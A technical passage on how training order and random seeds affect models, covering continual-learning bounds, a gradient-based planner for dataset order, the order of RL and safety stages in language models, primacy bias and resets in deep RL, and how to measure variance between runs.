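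A long series of small changes can be much worse. With 91 tasks, each line turned 1° from the one before, the last line is at right angles to the first. The model barely approaches the crossing point and ends with a loss of 0.97 on task 1, where the maximum is 1. Going straight from the first task to the last would have taken it to the crossing point, with no loss on any task. Evron and colleagues prove that the average loss over all the tasks can come arbitrarily close to its maximum in sequences built this way. Repeating the tasks prevents this. Their worst-case bound for a fixed cycle grows with the square of the number of tasks, whereas the bound for tasks drawn at random doesn't depend on that number.

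The example suggests placing dissimilar tasks next to each other. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that always trains next on the task with the largest current error. It lowered the average loss faster than random order did on artificial regression tasks and on image classification with a linear model. But they also constructed tasks on which a single pass in such an order fails catastrophically, no matter how many tasks there are. Allowing the rule to return to earlier tasks prevents this failure.

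Random order is safer in the worst case. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound proportional to 1/T^(1/4) on the expected loss after one random pass through T tasks. Random order alone therefore prevents catastrophic forgetting in long sequences, but halving the bound takes 16 times as many tasks.

All these guarantees require a parameter setting that fits every task, but fine-tuning datasets can conflict. If one dataset trains the model to refuse a request and another trains it to answer the same request, no setting fits both, and the model tends to follow the later dataset.

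### Predicting the better order from the commutator

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, ICML 2026) presents a planner that chooses whether a model should train on dataset A or dataset B first. The planner needs no training run in either order. The developer specifies a target, such as a set of test questions, and the planner chooses the order in four steps.

1. Compute the gradients g_A and g_B at the current parameters θ₀.
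2. Compute the Hessian-vector products H_B g_A and H_A g_B, and subtract the second from the first. The result, b, is the commutator without its factor of η².
3. Compute the target's gradient, g_E, at θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B), a point close to where either order would end.
4. Take the dot product σ = g_E · b. If σ is negative, train on A first, and if it is positive, train on B first.

The target's loss rises in the direction of g_E, so a negative σ means that training on A first gives a lower loss. The size of η²σ estimates the difference.

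As before, let loss A be θ²/2 and loss B be (θ − 1)²/2, with θ starting at 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, so b is 1. If the target's loss is (θ − 2)²/2, its gradient at 0.1 is −1.9, so σ is −1.9 and the planner puts A first. The planner predicts a difference in loss of 0.0190, and the true difference is 0.01905. If the target's loss were lowest at −1 instead, σ would be +1.1 and B should come first. The best order therefore depends on the target. The target can also be an existing skill that the developer wants to protect.

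To order many datasets, the planner compares them in pairs. In each comparison, a dataset gets points according to how strongly the planner favors putting it before the other, and the datasets with the highest totals go first. Suppose the example also has a dataset C, with loss (θ − 3)²/2. For the target at 2, the totals for A, B and C are 8, 2 and −10. Training in that order takes θ to 0.39, which is closer to 2 than any of the other five orders gets.

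Computing every match separately for 85 datasets would take 7,140 Hessian-vector products. Because the Hessian is symmetric, g_E · (H_B g_A) equals (H_B g_E) · g_A. If the planner uses the same target gradient for every match, it needs only one product per dataset, or 85 in all.

### How far the planner's results extend

Sweeney tested the planner on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The tests used instruction tuning, which trains on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The planner again predicted only once, at the start.

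| Type of training | Correct after 1 update per dataset | After 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 98.1% | 73.1% |
| Preference tuning | 98.9% | 72.2% |

In trials that compared all six orders of three datasets, the planner found the best order 87.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It also ordered 85 programming languages to prepare a model for Python. After one update per language, its order did better than about 99% of 500 random orders. With ten languages and five updates each, its order did better than 86% of random orders.

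These results are weak evidence about full training stages. Most of the language-model tests trained only two weight matrices in the last layer, about 1–2% of the parameters. When Sweeney trained the same kinds of matrices in eight layers, accuracy on text domains was 80.9%, versus 92.0% for the last layer alone. A full stage usually changes far more of the model over thousands of updates, and most developers use AdamW. With AdamW, the planner was right 47.7% of the time after five updates per dataset and 46.7% after 50, no better than guessing.

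The planner also saves little time when there are only two datasets. On one model, it took 0.81 seconds, while trying both orders took 0.74 seconds with one update per dataset and 10.8 seconds with 20 updates. It is most useful with many datasets, where it can shortlist orders for a developer to test by training.

### Orders of reinforcement learning

Full training runs provide better evidence about stages. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science and logic. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers tried all six orders of the domains and a mixture of the three. The table shows the best and worst orders by average accuracy.

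| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each domain | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, mathematics, science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
| Science, mathematics, logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

In the worst order, the earlier stages seem to have made logic harder to learn. Logic came last, so forgetting can't explain its low score. A developer who looks only for skills that decline after a stage would miss this effect.

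Yang and colleagues report a single accuracy for each order, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. But they repeated the experiment with puzzles in place of logic, and in both experiments every order with mathematics before science had a higher average than every order with science before mathematics. This is good evidence of a real effect in this model. They don't know the cause, and a model with different pretraining might do better with another order.

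Mixing gave the best average in both experiments, though some sequences did better on mathematics. But *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that models trained on mixed batches of chat and mathematics consistently did worse than the best single-domain models. Mixing generally led to higher chat scores and lower mathematics scores than sequential training. Training on chat before mathematics usually worked better than the reverse order.

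Measuring how domains affect one another can help in choosing a training order. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small language models in six social environments, such as job interviews and calendar scheduling. The researchers first measured how training in each environment changed performance in the others, then used the results to plan an order. With the same starting model and training budget, the planned order scored higher than a random order (0.584) and a deliberately bad one (0.562). The bad order put the hardest skill to preserve first and the most damaging environment last.

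Developers of large models also disagree about the order, and some change it between models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training on human preferences first, then on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. Preference training came first because it made answers shorter and less repetitive, which left more room for reasoning within the length limit. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a different order, concludes that the best order depends on the model's behaviour, and merges domains that don't conflict into one stage. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred language models, every round of reinforcement learning includes problems from all five domains in fixed proportions, so no domain comes last.

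### Supervised and preference stages

*Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that supervised training on example answers can undo earlier preference training. When supervised training followed direct preference optimization (DPO), the DPO loss rose again. The paper proposes alternating between the two objectives throughout training and proves that this can reach any desired trade-off between them.

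Two preference stages can also interfere with each other. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) used DPO to train models on harmlessness and helpfulness preferences, in both orders. It measured the reward margin, which is how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the original model. The harmlessness margin fell by 23.6% when helpfulness training followed, and the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8% when harmlessness training followed.

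Helpfulness and harmlessness partly conflict as objectives. After training on harmlessness alone, the model favoured the more helpful answer in only 38.1% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. In both orders, the model only partly forgot the earlier objective, still scoring above 50% on it at the end. If retaining both objectives equally matters most, these results favour training on harmlessness first, but they cover only one pair of objectives.

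### Safety training before or after capability training

A developer can teach a model to refuse harmful requests before or after teaching it to reason. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that reasoning training weakened a model's existing safety, and that safety training afterwards restored it but lowered scores on three reasoning benchmarks. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a model keeps its reasoning ability when safety training comes last but is limited to a low-rank update, which has far fewer adjustable numbers than the full weight matrices.

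Safety can also go up and down over several stages of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the checkpoints that the Olmo 3 developers released. In one branch, the rate of unsafe answers on a benchmark fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised training, rose during DPO, and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Because the stages used different data and objectives, these figures don't isolate the effect of order, but they show that testing only the final model can miss a loss of safety at an earlier stage.

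Developers can also teach safety before fine-tuning starts. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that combined safety with general reasoning. This stage cut the success rate of attacks by 72% to 81% compared with the base models, and most of the protection remained after fine-tuning without safety data.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, isolated the effect of the last data in pretraining. They made six copies of a billion-parameter model that had trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different source. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then went through identical supervised training and DPO.

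After supervised training, the copies were within about one percentage point of one another on refusals, instruction following and general ability. DPO, which rewarded helpfulness, then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web copy but only 24.0 in the safety copy. When reinforcement learning was used to teach the copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy.

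A test of the order itself used two further copies trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text. Refusals fell by an average of 21 points during DPO when the safety text came last, and by 36 when it came first.

This is strong evidence that tests after one stage can miss differences that appear in the next, but weaker evidence for putting safety text last in a large pretraining run. When the same 500 million tokens followed 504 billion tokens instead of 49 billion, the protection shrank from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, it was about 0.5. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. A classifier found at most a slight difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were, so the extra refusals didn't clearly make the model safer.

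### Mixing, replay and merging

If all the data is available at once, developers can mix it instead of choosing an order. They still have to choose the proportions, and conflicting objectives still interfere with each other.

When datasets must come in sequence, replay can reduce forgetting by including some earlier data in later stages. *Replay on Demand* (2026) tested replay in continued pretraining, where a model trains on more text from a new language or field. A fixed amount of replay reduced forgetting overall, but the sources that suffered most without replay usually suffered most with it, so average forgetting can hide severe damage to one skill. Adjusting replay to demand made the losses more even.

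A third approach is to train a separate model on each domain and then merge the models' parameters. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes this and mixed training as the two usual approaches to multi-domain reinforcement learning in leading models. Merging avoids training on the domains in sequence, but it can still cause interference when the models' parameter changes conflict.

### Testing an order on a small budget

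For two datasets, a few short runs can compare the main options.

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint, with the same amount of each dataset, and use the optimizer planned for the full run. Complete the learning-rate schedule in each short run.
2. Choose a test for every skill that matters, including those the starting model already has. For safety, test both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar.
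3. Train on A then B, B then A, and a mixture of both. Also try each sequence with a small share of the earlier data, say 5%, replayed in the second stage. Train on each dataset alone for comparison. Use at least two seeds for each option.
4. Run every test before training and after each stage. If a skill declines during a later stage, the model is forgetting it, and replay may help. If a skill never reaches the level it reached when trained alone, the earlier stage may be interfering with learning, so try the other order or mixing.
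5. Repeat the closest comparisons with runs several times longer. The planner's falling accuracy shows that the better order after a few updates may not be the better one later.
6. Put the best two options through a short version of any stages that will follow. The copies in the experiment by Lu and colleagues looked alike until DPO began.

Five datasets can be arranged in 120 orders but form only 20 ordered pairs, so testing the pairs first takes less compute. The results suggest which datasets damage other skills and should come early, and which skills are fragile and should be trained late. Developers can then use these results to choose a few full sequences and compare them with training on all the datasets mixed together. If mixing does about as well on every important skill, it is preferable because it is simpler.

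## Early experience and random seeds in deep reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent generates its own training data, so a poor start can make the later data worse. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the agent is a neural network, has two well-known problems of this kind. Some agents train so heavily on their first experiences that they stop learning from later ones, and runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different scores.

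### How the replay buffer fills up

Many agents store their experiences in a replay buffer. Each entry records a situation, the action the agent took, the reward, and the situation that followed. After each step, the agent adds the new experience to the buffer and updates its network on a random batch of stored experiences. The updated network then chooses the next action, so training affects which data the agent collects.

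The replay ratio, also called the update-to-data ratio, is the number of updates per step in the environment. With a high ratio, an agent learns more from each experience, which is useful when experience is slow to collect, as with a robot.

Early experiences stay in the buffer longest, so the agent trains on them most. Suppose each update draws 256 experiences and the replay ratio is 1. One batch is about a quarter of the buffer's size when it holds 1,000 experiences, but only about 0.03% when it holds a million. In a run of a million steps, the agent draws the experience from step i about 256 × ln(1,000,000/i) times, which is roughly 1,770 times for step 1,000, 180 times for step 500,000 and 27 times for step 900,000. A replay ratio of 32 multiplies these counts by 32.

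These counts alone don't give early experience more influence on the final network. Updates near the end of the run draw old and new experiences equally often, and in supervised training the recency effect usually favours later data. The danger comes in the first few thousand steps, when the agent trains repeatedly on a small set of experiences from a policy (its rule for choosing actions) that is still close to random.

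### Training too long on the first experiences

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) gave the name primacy bias to an agent's tendency to overfit its early experience and learn less from what comes later. They demonstrated it by training a simulated four-legged robot to run, using soft actor-critic (SAC). This algorithm trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to predict the total future reward of an action.

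One agent trained normally, with one update per step. Another collected 100 experiences, made 100,000 updates on them, and then trained normally. After almost a million more steps, this "heavily primed" agent still hadn't recovered.

No one would train like this in practice, so they also tested an ordinary agent with a replay ratio of 9, which did badly on the same task. They gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh parameters. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible score, so the failing agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

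This is close to an experiment on data order. The new agent drew the old experiences at random from a full buffer, while the failing agent had trained on them as they arrived. But the new agent also went on to collect its own experiences, so order wasn't the only difference.

### Resetting the network and keeping the buffer

Nikishin and colleagues proposed a simple remedy. At regular intervals, give some or all of the network's layers new random parameters, keep the replay buffer, and carry on training. They tried it with three algorithms:

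- **SPR**, on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience each (the Atari 100k benchmark). They reset the last of five layers every 20,000 steps.
- **SAC**, on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite. They reset all the networks every 200,000 steps.
- **DrQ**, which learns similar control tasks from images. They reset the last three of seven layers every 200,000 steps.

The scores are interquartile means (IQMs), which average the results after leaving out the lowest and highest quarters. On Atari, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, resets raised the IQM from 0.380 to 0.478. On the control tasks, where the maximum is 1,000, resets raised it from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ.

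The plain mean on Atari rose much more, from 0.578 to 0.911, but over half of that increase came from one game, Up N Down. Resets raised the score in 18 of the 26 games and lowered it in the other eight, including Pong.

The figures for SAC compare each version at its best settings. At fixed replay ratios, the effect of resets changes direction:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
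|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per step, resets seem to hurt performance, though the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap. Their main benefit is making high replay ratios usable. Nikishin and colleagues correctly point out that a reset adds no computation, but SAC with resets reached its best score at nine times as many updates per step as SAC without them.

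A reset works because most of what the agent has learned about its environment is still in the buffer. The new layers can train on a large and varied set of experiences, whereas the original layers started with a few experiences from a nearly random policy. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. Resetting the layers to their original initial parameters worked about as well as drawing new ones, so unlucky initial parameters didn't cause the problem.

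The drawback is that performance drops suddenly after each reset. In simulation the agent often recovers within a few thousand steps, but this may be unacceptable for a physical robot or a system with real users. The developer also needs room to store the buffer and must choose which layers to reset and how often. Nikishin and colleagues suggest 3 to 10 resets per run. The choice of layers matters because resetting the whole network noticeably hurt the performance of SPR, which relies on its early layers to interpret the images.

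### Four explanations for the failure

A reset removes every fault in the layers it replaces, so it can't show which one caused the failure. The test with a fresh agent can't show this either. Researchers have proposed four explanations, each of which predicts something a developer can measure.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | The critic is accurate on stored experiences but wrong on new ones |
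| Overestimated values | The critic predicts impossibly high rewards, even for stored experiences |
| Loss of plasticity | The network learns new targets more slowly than a fresh network would |
| Dormant units | A growing share of the network's units output almost nothing |

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, spinning an object with a simulated finger. They collected 1,000 random experiences and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. More priming delayed learning, but many agents eventually recovered. During priming, the critic's predictions for the stored experiences grew far too large. An overfitted critic should predict those experiences accurately, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

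The overestimates can compound because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. Its target for an action is the reward plus a discounted prediction for the next situation. Suppose every reward is 1 and the discount is 0.99. The correct value is then 100, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Suppose also that the critic always overestimates the value of the next action by 2% because the agent has never tried it. If the current estimate is v, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.02 × v, or 1 + 1.0098v. This is always larger than v, so the estimate grows without limit. In normal training, the agent would correct the error by trying the overrated action, but during priming it collects no new experience.

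To test this account, Hussing and colleagues pushed the actor towards actions already in the buffer. The predictions still grew, but much less. They then changed the critic so that it divides its internal feature vector by the vector's length. This keeps the features small, and the last layer sets the scale of the predictions. With this change, the predictions stayed reasonable during priming, and the agent began to learn as soon as normal training resumed.

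The change also helped in ordinary training. On 15 control tasks, the modified SAC with 8 updates per step matched the average score of SAC with resets and 32 updates per step. On harder tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than random actions, while the modified version did very well with one update per step. Resets probably failed there because the agent had never earned enough reward to fill the buffer with useful experience.

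Overestimated values don't explain everything either, because with 32 updates per step, resetting the modified agent's actor improved its score, and resetting the critic too improved it further. Hussing and colleagues also saw predictions explode at arbitrary points in a run, not just near the start. So part of what people call primacy bias may depend little on which experiences came first.

The evidence on overfitting is mixed. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for it, partly helped in the finger task. But Nikishin and colleagues tried 11 strengths of a penalty on large parameters, similar to weight decay, with the four-legged robot, and none helped the primed agent recover. In ordinary training, weight decay and dropout both lowered SAC's scores.

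Loss of plasticity is a broader problem, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn anything new. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes how Lyle and colleagues measured it by training networks to fit new random labels. The survey lists three mechanisms, which don't always occur together: units that stop responding, parameters that grow too large, and internal features that become too alike. Hussing and colleagues saw signs of the third in some primed agents, whose features collapsed when the inflated predictions suddenly dropped. Only some of these agents recovered.

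*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the concept of dormant units, whose output is close to zero. Developers can track them with the dormancy ratio, the share of units outside the final layer that are dormant. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that dormant units accompany poor performance in Atari agents, but says it is unclear whether they cause plasticity loss or are just a symptom of it.

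When an agent is failing, the critic's predictions are the easiest thing to check first. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, no action can be worth more than 100, excluding SAC's bonus for varied actions. Predictions in the thousands mean the critic has diverged, and normalisation is then a more direct remedy than resets.

### Alternatives to resets since 2022

Research on high replay ratios has moved towards networks that don't need to be repaired during training. *R2R2* (2026) traces this shift through the BRO, SimBa and SimbaV2 architectures, which rely on normalisation and other forms of regularisation. It describes replay ratios of about 20 as a recent trend.

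Raising the learning rate again during training can have some of the same benefits as a reset. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) compared the two on Atari games. When the learning rate was repeatedly raised and lowered, performance also dropped at first, but the agent recovered faster than after a reset and ended with a higher score in most games. These gains came at high replay ratios. When the agent made only one update for every four steps, resets helped little, if at all, which agrees with the first row of the SAC table.

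*AltNet* (2025) uses two networks to avoid the drop in performance after a reset. One acts while the other, which has just been reset, learns from the same experiences, and later they swap roles.

Resetting the networks can also fall short when the environment causes the problem. Most simulations return the robot to a starting position after a fixed time. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) removed this feature, which made learning harder, and resetting the networks every 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 steps didn't fully restore performance.

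### When every batch is fresh

In most reinforcement learning of language models, the model writes new answers for every batch instead of reusing old ones from a long-lived replay buffer. Training only on newly generated data is called on-policy.

The arithmetic of the replay buffer doesn't apply here, because training doesn't keep reusing old answers. The problem of a critic's estimates running out of control doesn't apply to GRPO, a widely used algorithm that has no critic and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. Either problem can return if a developer adds a buffer or a critic. *DyJR* (2026), for example, compares several methods that replay a language model's earlier answers.

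Resets don't carry over directly to language models either. A language model's knowledge is in its parameters, so a full reset would destroy it, and there is no buffer to rebuild it from. Going back to the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning would keep that knowledge but lose the run's progress. Even for smaller agents, remedies that work with a buffer often fail without one, according to *AltNet*'s summary of *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *AltNet* reports gains both with and without a buffer, because its second network can learn from the first one's new experience.

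The feedback between behaviour and data does carry over. If GRPO samples eight answers to a problem and all of them are wrong, they get equal scores and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will get at least one right answer in eight about 94% of the time, compared with about 8% for a model that solves it 1% of the time. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve fairly often. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that this favours problems on which the model succeeds at the start and can make it worse at solving others. A lucky early answer to a hard problem may also cause one run to develop differently from another.

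*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "primacy bias" in another sense, to mean a model's reliance on what it learned in pretraining, which the paper treats as the early experience. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

The first demonstration used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In pretraining, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. Training with GRPO then reduced the pretrained network's coverage, the share of images for which at least one of several sampled answers was right. It did not reduce coverage in networks that began with random parameters. Training on the rare digits raised coverage at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones.

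This looks more like interference between training stages than like the problem Nikishin and colleagues found. It suggests that what a model learned before reinforcement learning limits what it learns next, but it doesn't show whether the first batches of a reinforcement learning run have a lasting effect. A developer could test this by starting several runs from one checkpoint, giving them different problems for the first few dozen updates and the same problems afterwards, and checking whether the gap between them closes.

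### One failed run in five

Variation between seeds is an old problem in deep reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues took ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split them into two groups of five, and plotted the average of each group. The two curves looked like the results of two different methods.

Suppose five runs of one algorithm score 0, 76, 80, 82 and 86, so four succeed and one fails completely.

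| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 64.8 ± 36.4 |
| Median | 80 |
| Interquartile mean | 79.3 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the interquartile mean | 25 to 85 |

No run scored near the mean of 64.8. If one run in five fails on average, two groups of five runs will contain different numbers of failures about 68% of the time, and each extra failure lowers a group's mean by about 16 points. Someone comparing the two groups could easily conclude that one group used a better method.

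*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) popularised the interquartile mean for this reason, together with bootstrap intervals. With the five runs here, the interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst. To get the interval, a program draws five scores from the list at random, allowing repeats, and computes their interquartile mean. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval in the example extends down to 25 because about 6% of the draws include the failed run three or more times.

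Both Nikishin and colleagues and Hussing and colleagues report interquartile means. Across many games, this also stops one game, such as Up N Down, from dominating the summary. But the interquartile mean of 79.3 almost completely hides the failed run. Anyone who will train the system only once needs to know how often training fails, so the number of failed runs should appear next to the average. If one in five runs fails on average, a set of five will all succeed about a third of the time, so five runs can be too few to reveal the problem.

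### Seeds in reinforcement learning of language models

*LODESTAR* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of data order. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the prompts given to a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Three runs used the same pool of 1,939 questions but grouped and ordered them differently. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points, while repeating one run with the same seed changed its score by 0.10 points. These estimates are rough because they come from three orders and one repeat, but they suggest that order mattered more than hardware nondeterminism in this system.

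Other repeated runs show a similarly modest spread in average scores. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, the standard deviation over three seeds was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Three nearly identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) differed by about 2 points. Much of that 2-point difference may be noise in the tests, since scoring one model twice gave differences of 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks.

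Average accuracy can vary little between training runs even when accuracy on a small benchmark varies a lot. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) repeated the training of a 4-billion-parameter model three times. The standard deviation was 0.2 points for average accuracy but 5.1 points on AIME, a mathematics competition benchmark with only 30 problems.

Even modest variation between seeds can reverse a comparison between similar methods. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a new method, Cue-GRPO, with ordinary GRPO on three seeds. With one attempt per problem, Cue-GRPO was ahead by 1.0 point on the seed used in the paper's main experiment and behind by 0.1 and 0.5 points on the other two. With 256 attempts per problem, it led on all three seeds by 2.3 to 4.4 points, which is stronger evidence that it achieves its aim of making solutions more varied.

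Careful retesting has failed to confirm several reported gains in reasoning. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten evaluations on the smallest benchmarks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train three Open-RS models from it and described them as much better, but these scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The largest gain, 2.6 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same DeepSeek model, scored 37.0% and also improved on other benchmarks.

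Gains were clearer when reinforcement learning started from a model without such reasoning training. One method, Oat-Zero, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 64.3% to 79.4%. The retests therefore show only that many small gains were within the noise, not that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning.

The seeds in that study changed the answers that a finished model gave. Hochlehnert and colleagues didn't repeat the training, so a clear gain shows that one published model is better, but it doesn't show that the recipe would produce another model as good.

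Training many times can reveal rare runs that three seeds would probably miss. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model's answers at random, so the reward did not depend on whether they were correct. In one experiment, they trained a model 16 times on stored answers from an earlier version of itself. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points. One run reached 80.0%, while the other 15 gained an average of only about 0.4 points. A researcher who reported only the best seed would have reported a 66.5-point gain from random rewards.

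Runs can also fall into two groups. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites from screenshots. Across five seeds, the agent correctly clicked a filter for remote jobs in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test situations. In an earlier draft, they had concluded from 0 successes in 14 that training couldn't teach this skill.

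After ten runs, the results seemed to form one cluster near 9% and another near 80%. The interquartile mean was 56%, with a 95% interval from 19% to 81%. A test for two clusters gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The training combined reinforcement learning with imitation of corrected actions, so the instability may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

To look for the source of the variation, Sahu and Pandey collected three fresh sets of experience and trained on each with eight seeds. For the hardest skill, the set of experience accounted for about 48% of the variance and the training seed for about 10%. Most of the rest was variation between runs that neither factor explained. Three sets are too few for a precise split, but a related comparison also suggests that the set of experience is a major source of variation. When they drew smaller samples from one set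 instead of collecting new sets, the standard deviation fell by half, and none of 24 runs failed badly, compared with three of ten on fresh data.

A developer who changes the seed but reuses the same collected experience can greatly underestimate how much scores vary between runs. Repeated runs should include the collection step whenever a later user of the recipe would have to collect new data. The developer should also choose the main seed before seeing any results and publish the score of every run, including failures.

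## Measuring how much results vary between runs

Run-to-run variance is the spread of results over repeated runs of one training recipe. Researchers usually report it as a standard deviation, which has the same units as the score. Ordinary supervised training uses the same dataset in every run, so a developer can change only the data order and measure how much the result varies. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a new seed also changes the data that the agent collects.

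### Varying one seed at a time

The procedure needs a training program with a separate seed for each source of randomness.

1. Fix every seed and train several times. Any spread that remains comes from hardware nondeterminism or from randomness in the evaluation.
2. Change only the data-order seed from run to run. The augmentation should stay the same, so that every run sees the same altered images in a different sequence.
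3. Do the same for the initial parameters and for each other source.
4. Change all the seeds together, using the same number of runs.
5. Compare the standard deviations.

Jordan applied this design to a small image classifier, training it 4,000 times per condition on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With every seed fixed, repeated runs gave identical networks. After four epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.45 percentage points when all the seeds varied and 0.38 when only the initial parameters did. After 64 epochs, these standard deviations were 0.160 and 0.158, and varying only the data order or only the augmentation also gave about as much spread as varying all the seeds. Fixing the shuffle therefore doesn't make scores steadier in a run of that length if anything else still varies.

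### Why the separate variances don't add up

Suppose a score depends on two seeds, each of which acts like a fair coin that shows +1 or −1. If the score is the sum of the coins, varying either one alone gives a variance of 1, and varying both gives 2. If the score is their product, it is always +1 or −1, so varying either coin alone gives the same variance, 1, as varying both.

Long training runs behave more like the product, because training magnifies small differences. On the hill-shaped loss −θ²/2, each update with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance between two runs by 1.1, so a gap of 0.001 grows to 1 after 73 updates. In a neural network, this growth slows once the runs have settled into different valleys. The distance between them then hardly depends on the size or cause of the original difference, and another source of randomness can't increase it much.

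Jordan repeated Summers and Dinneen's 2021 test of a tiny change to one initial weight, multiplying a random weight by 1.001 and counting how often the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on test images. In short runs, they disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of the images, compared with about 8.5% for two networks with entirely different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively. Changing only the first batch of data had a similar effect.

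The two networks disagreed less the later in training Jordan made the change. The effect of a late change has fewer updates in which to grow, and the run may already have settled into one region of low loss.

This sensitivity may explain why earlier studies disagree about which source of variation matters most. Jordan cites two studies that found a larger effect from the initial parameters and one that found a larger effect from the data order. In a long enough run, either alone may produce nearly all the variation.

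### How much of the spread comes from the test set

In the largest experiment, Jordan trained the same classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

To find out whether the highest-scoring runs had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. A developer who picks the seed with the highest test accuracy is therefore mostly selecting for luck on those images.

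The explanation is that a trained network's errors on different images are almost independent. Knowing that a run got one image wrong says very little about whether it got another wrong. The test accuracy then behaves like the average of many separate coin flips, each with its own bias, and its variance is

(1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

Here n is the number of test images and ε_i is the fraction of runs that get image i wrong. Images that every run gets right add nothing to the variance. Suppose every run classifies 9,000 images correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 1,000. The average accuracy is 95%, and the standard deviation is about 16 images, or 0.16 percentage points.

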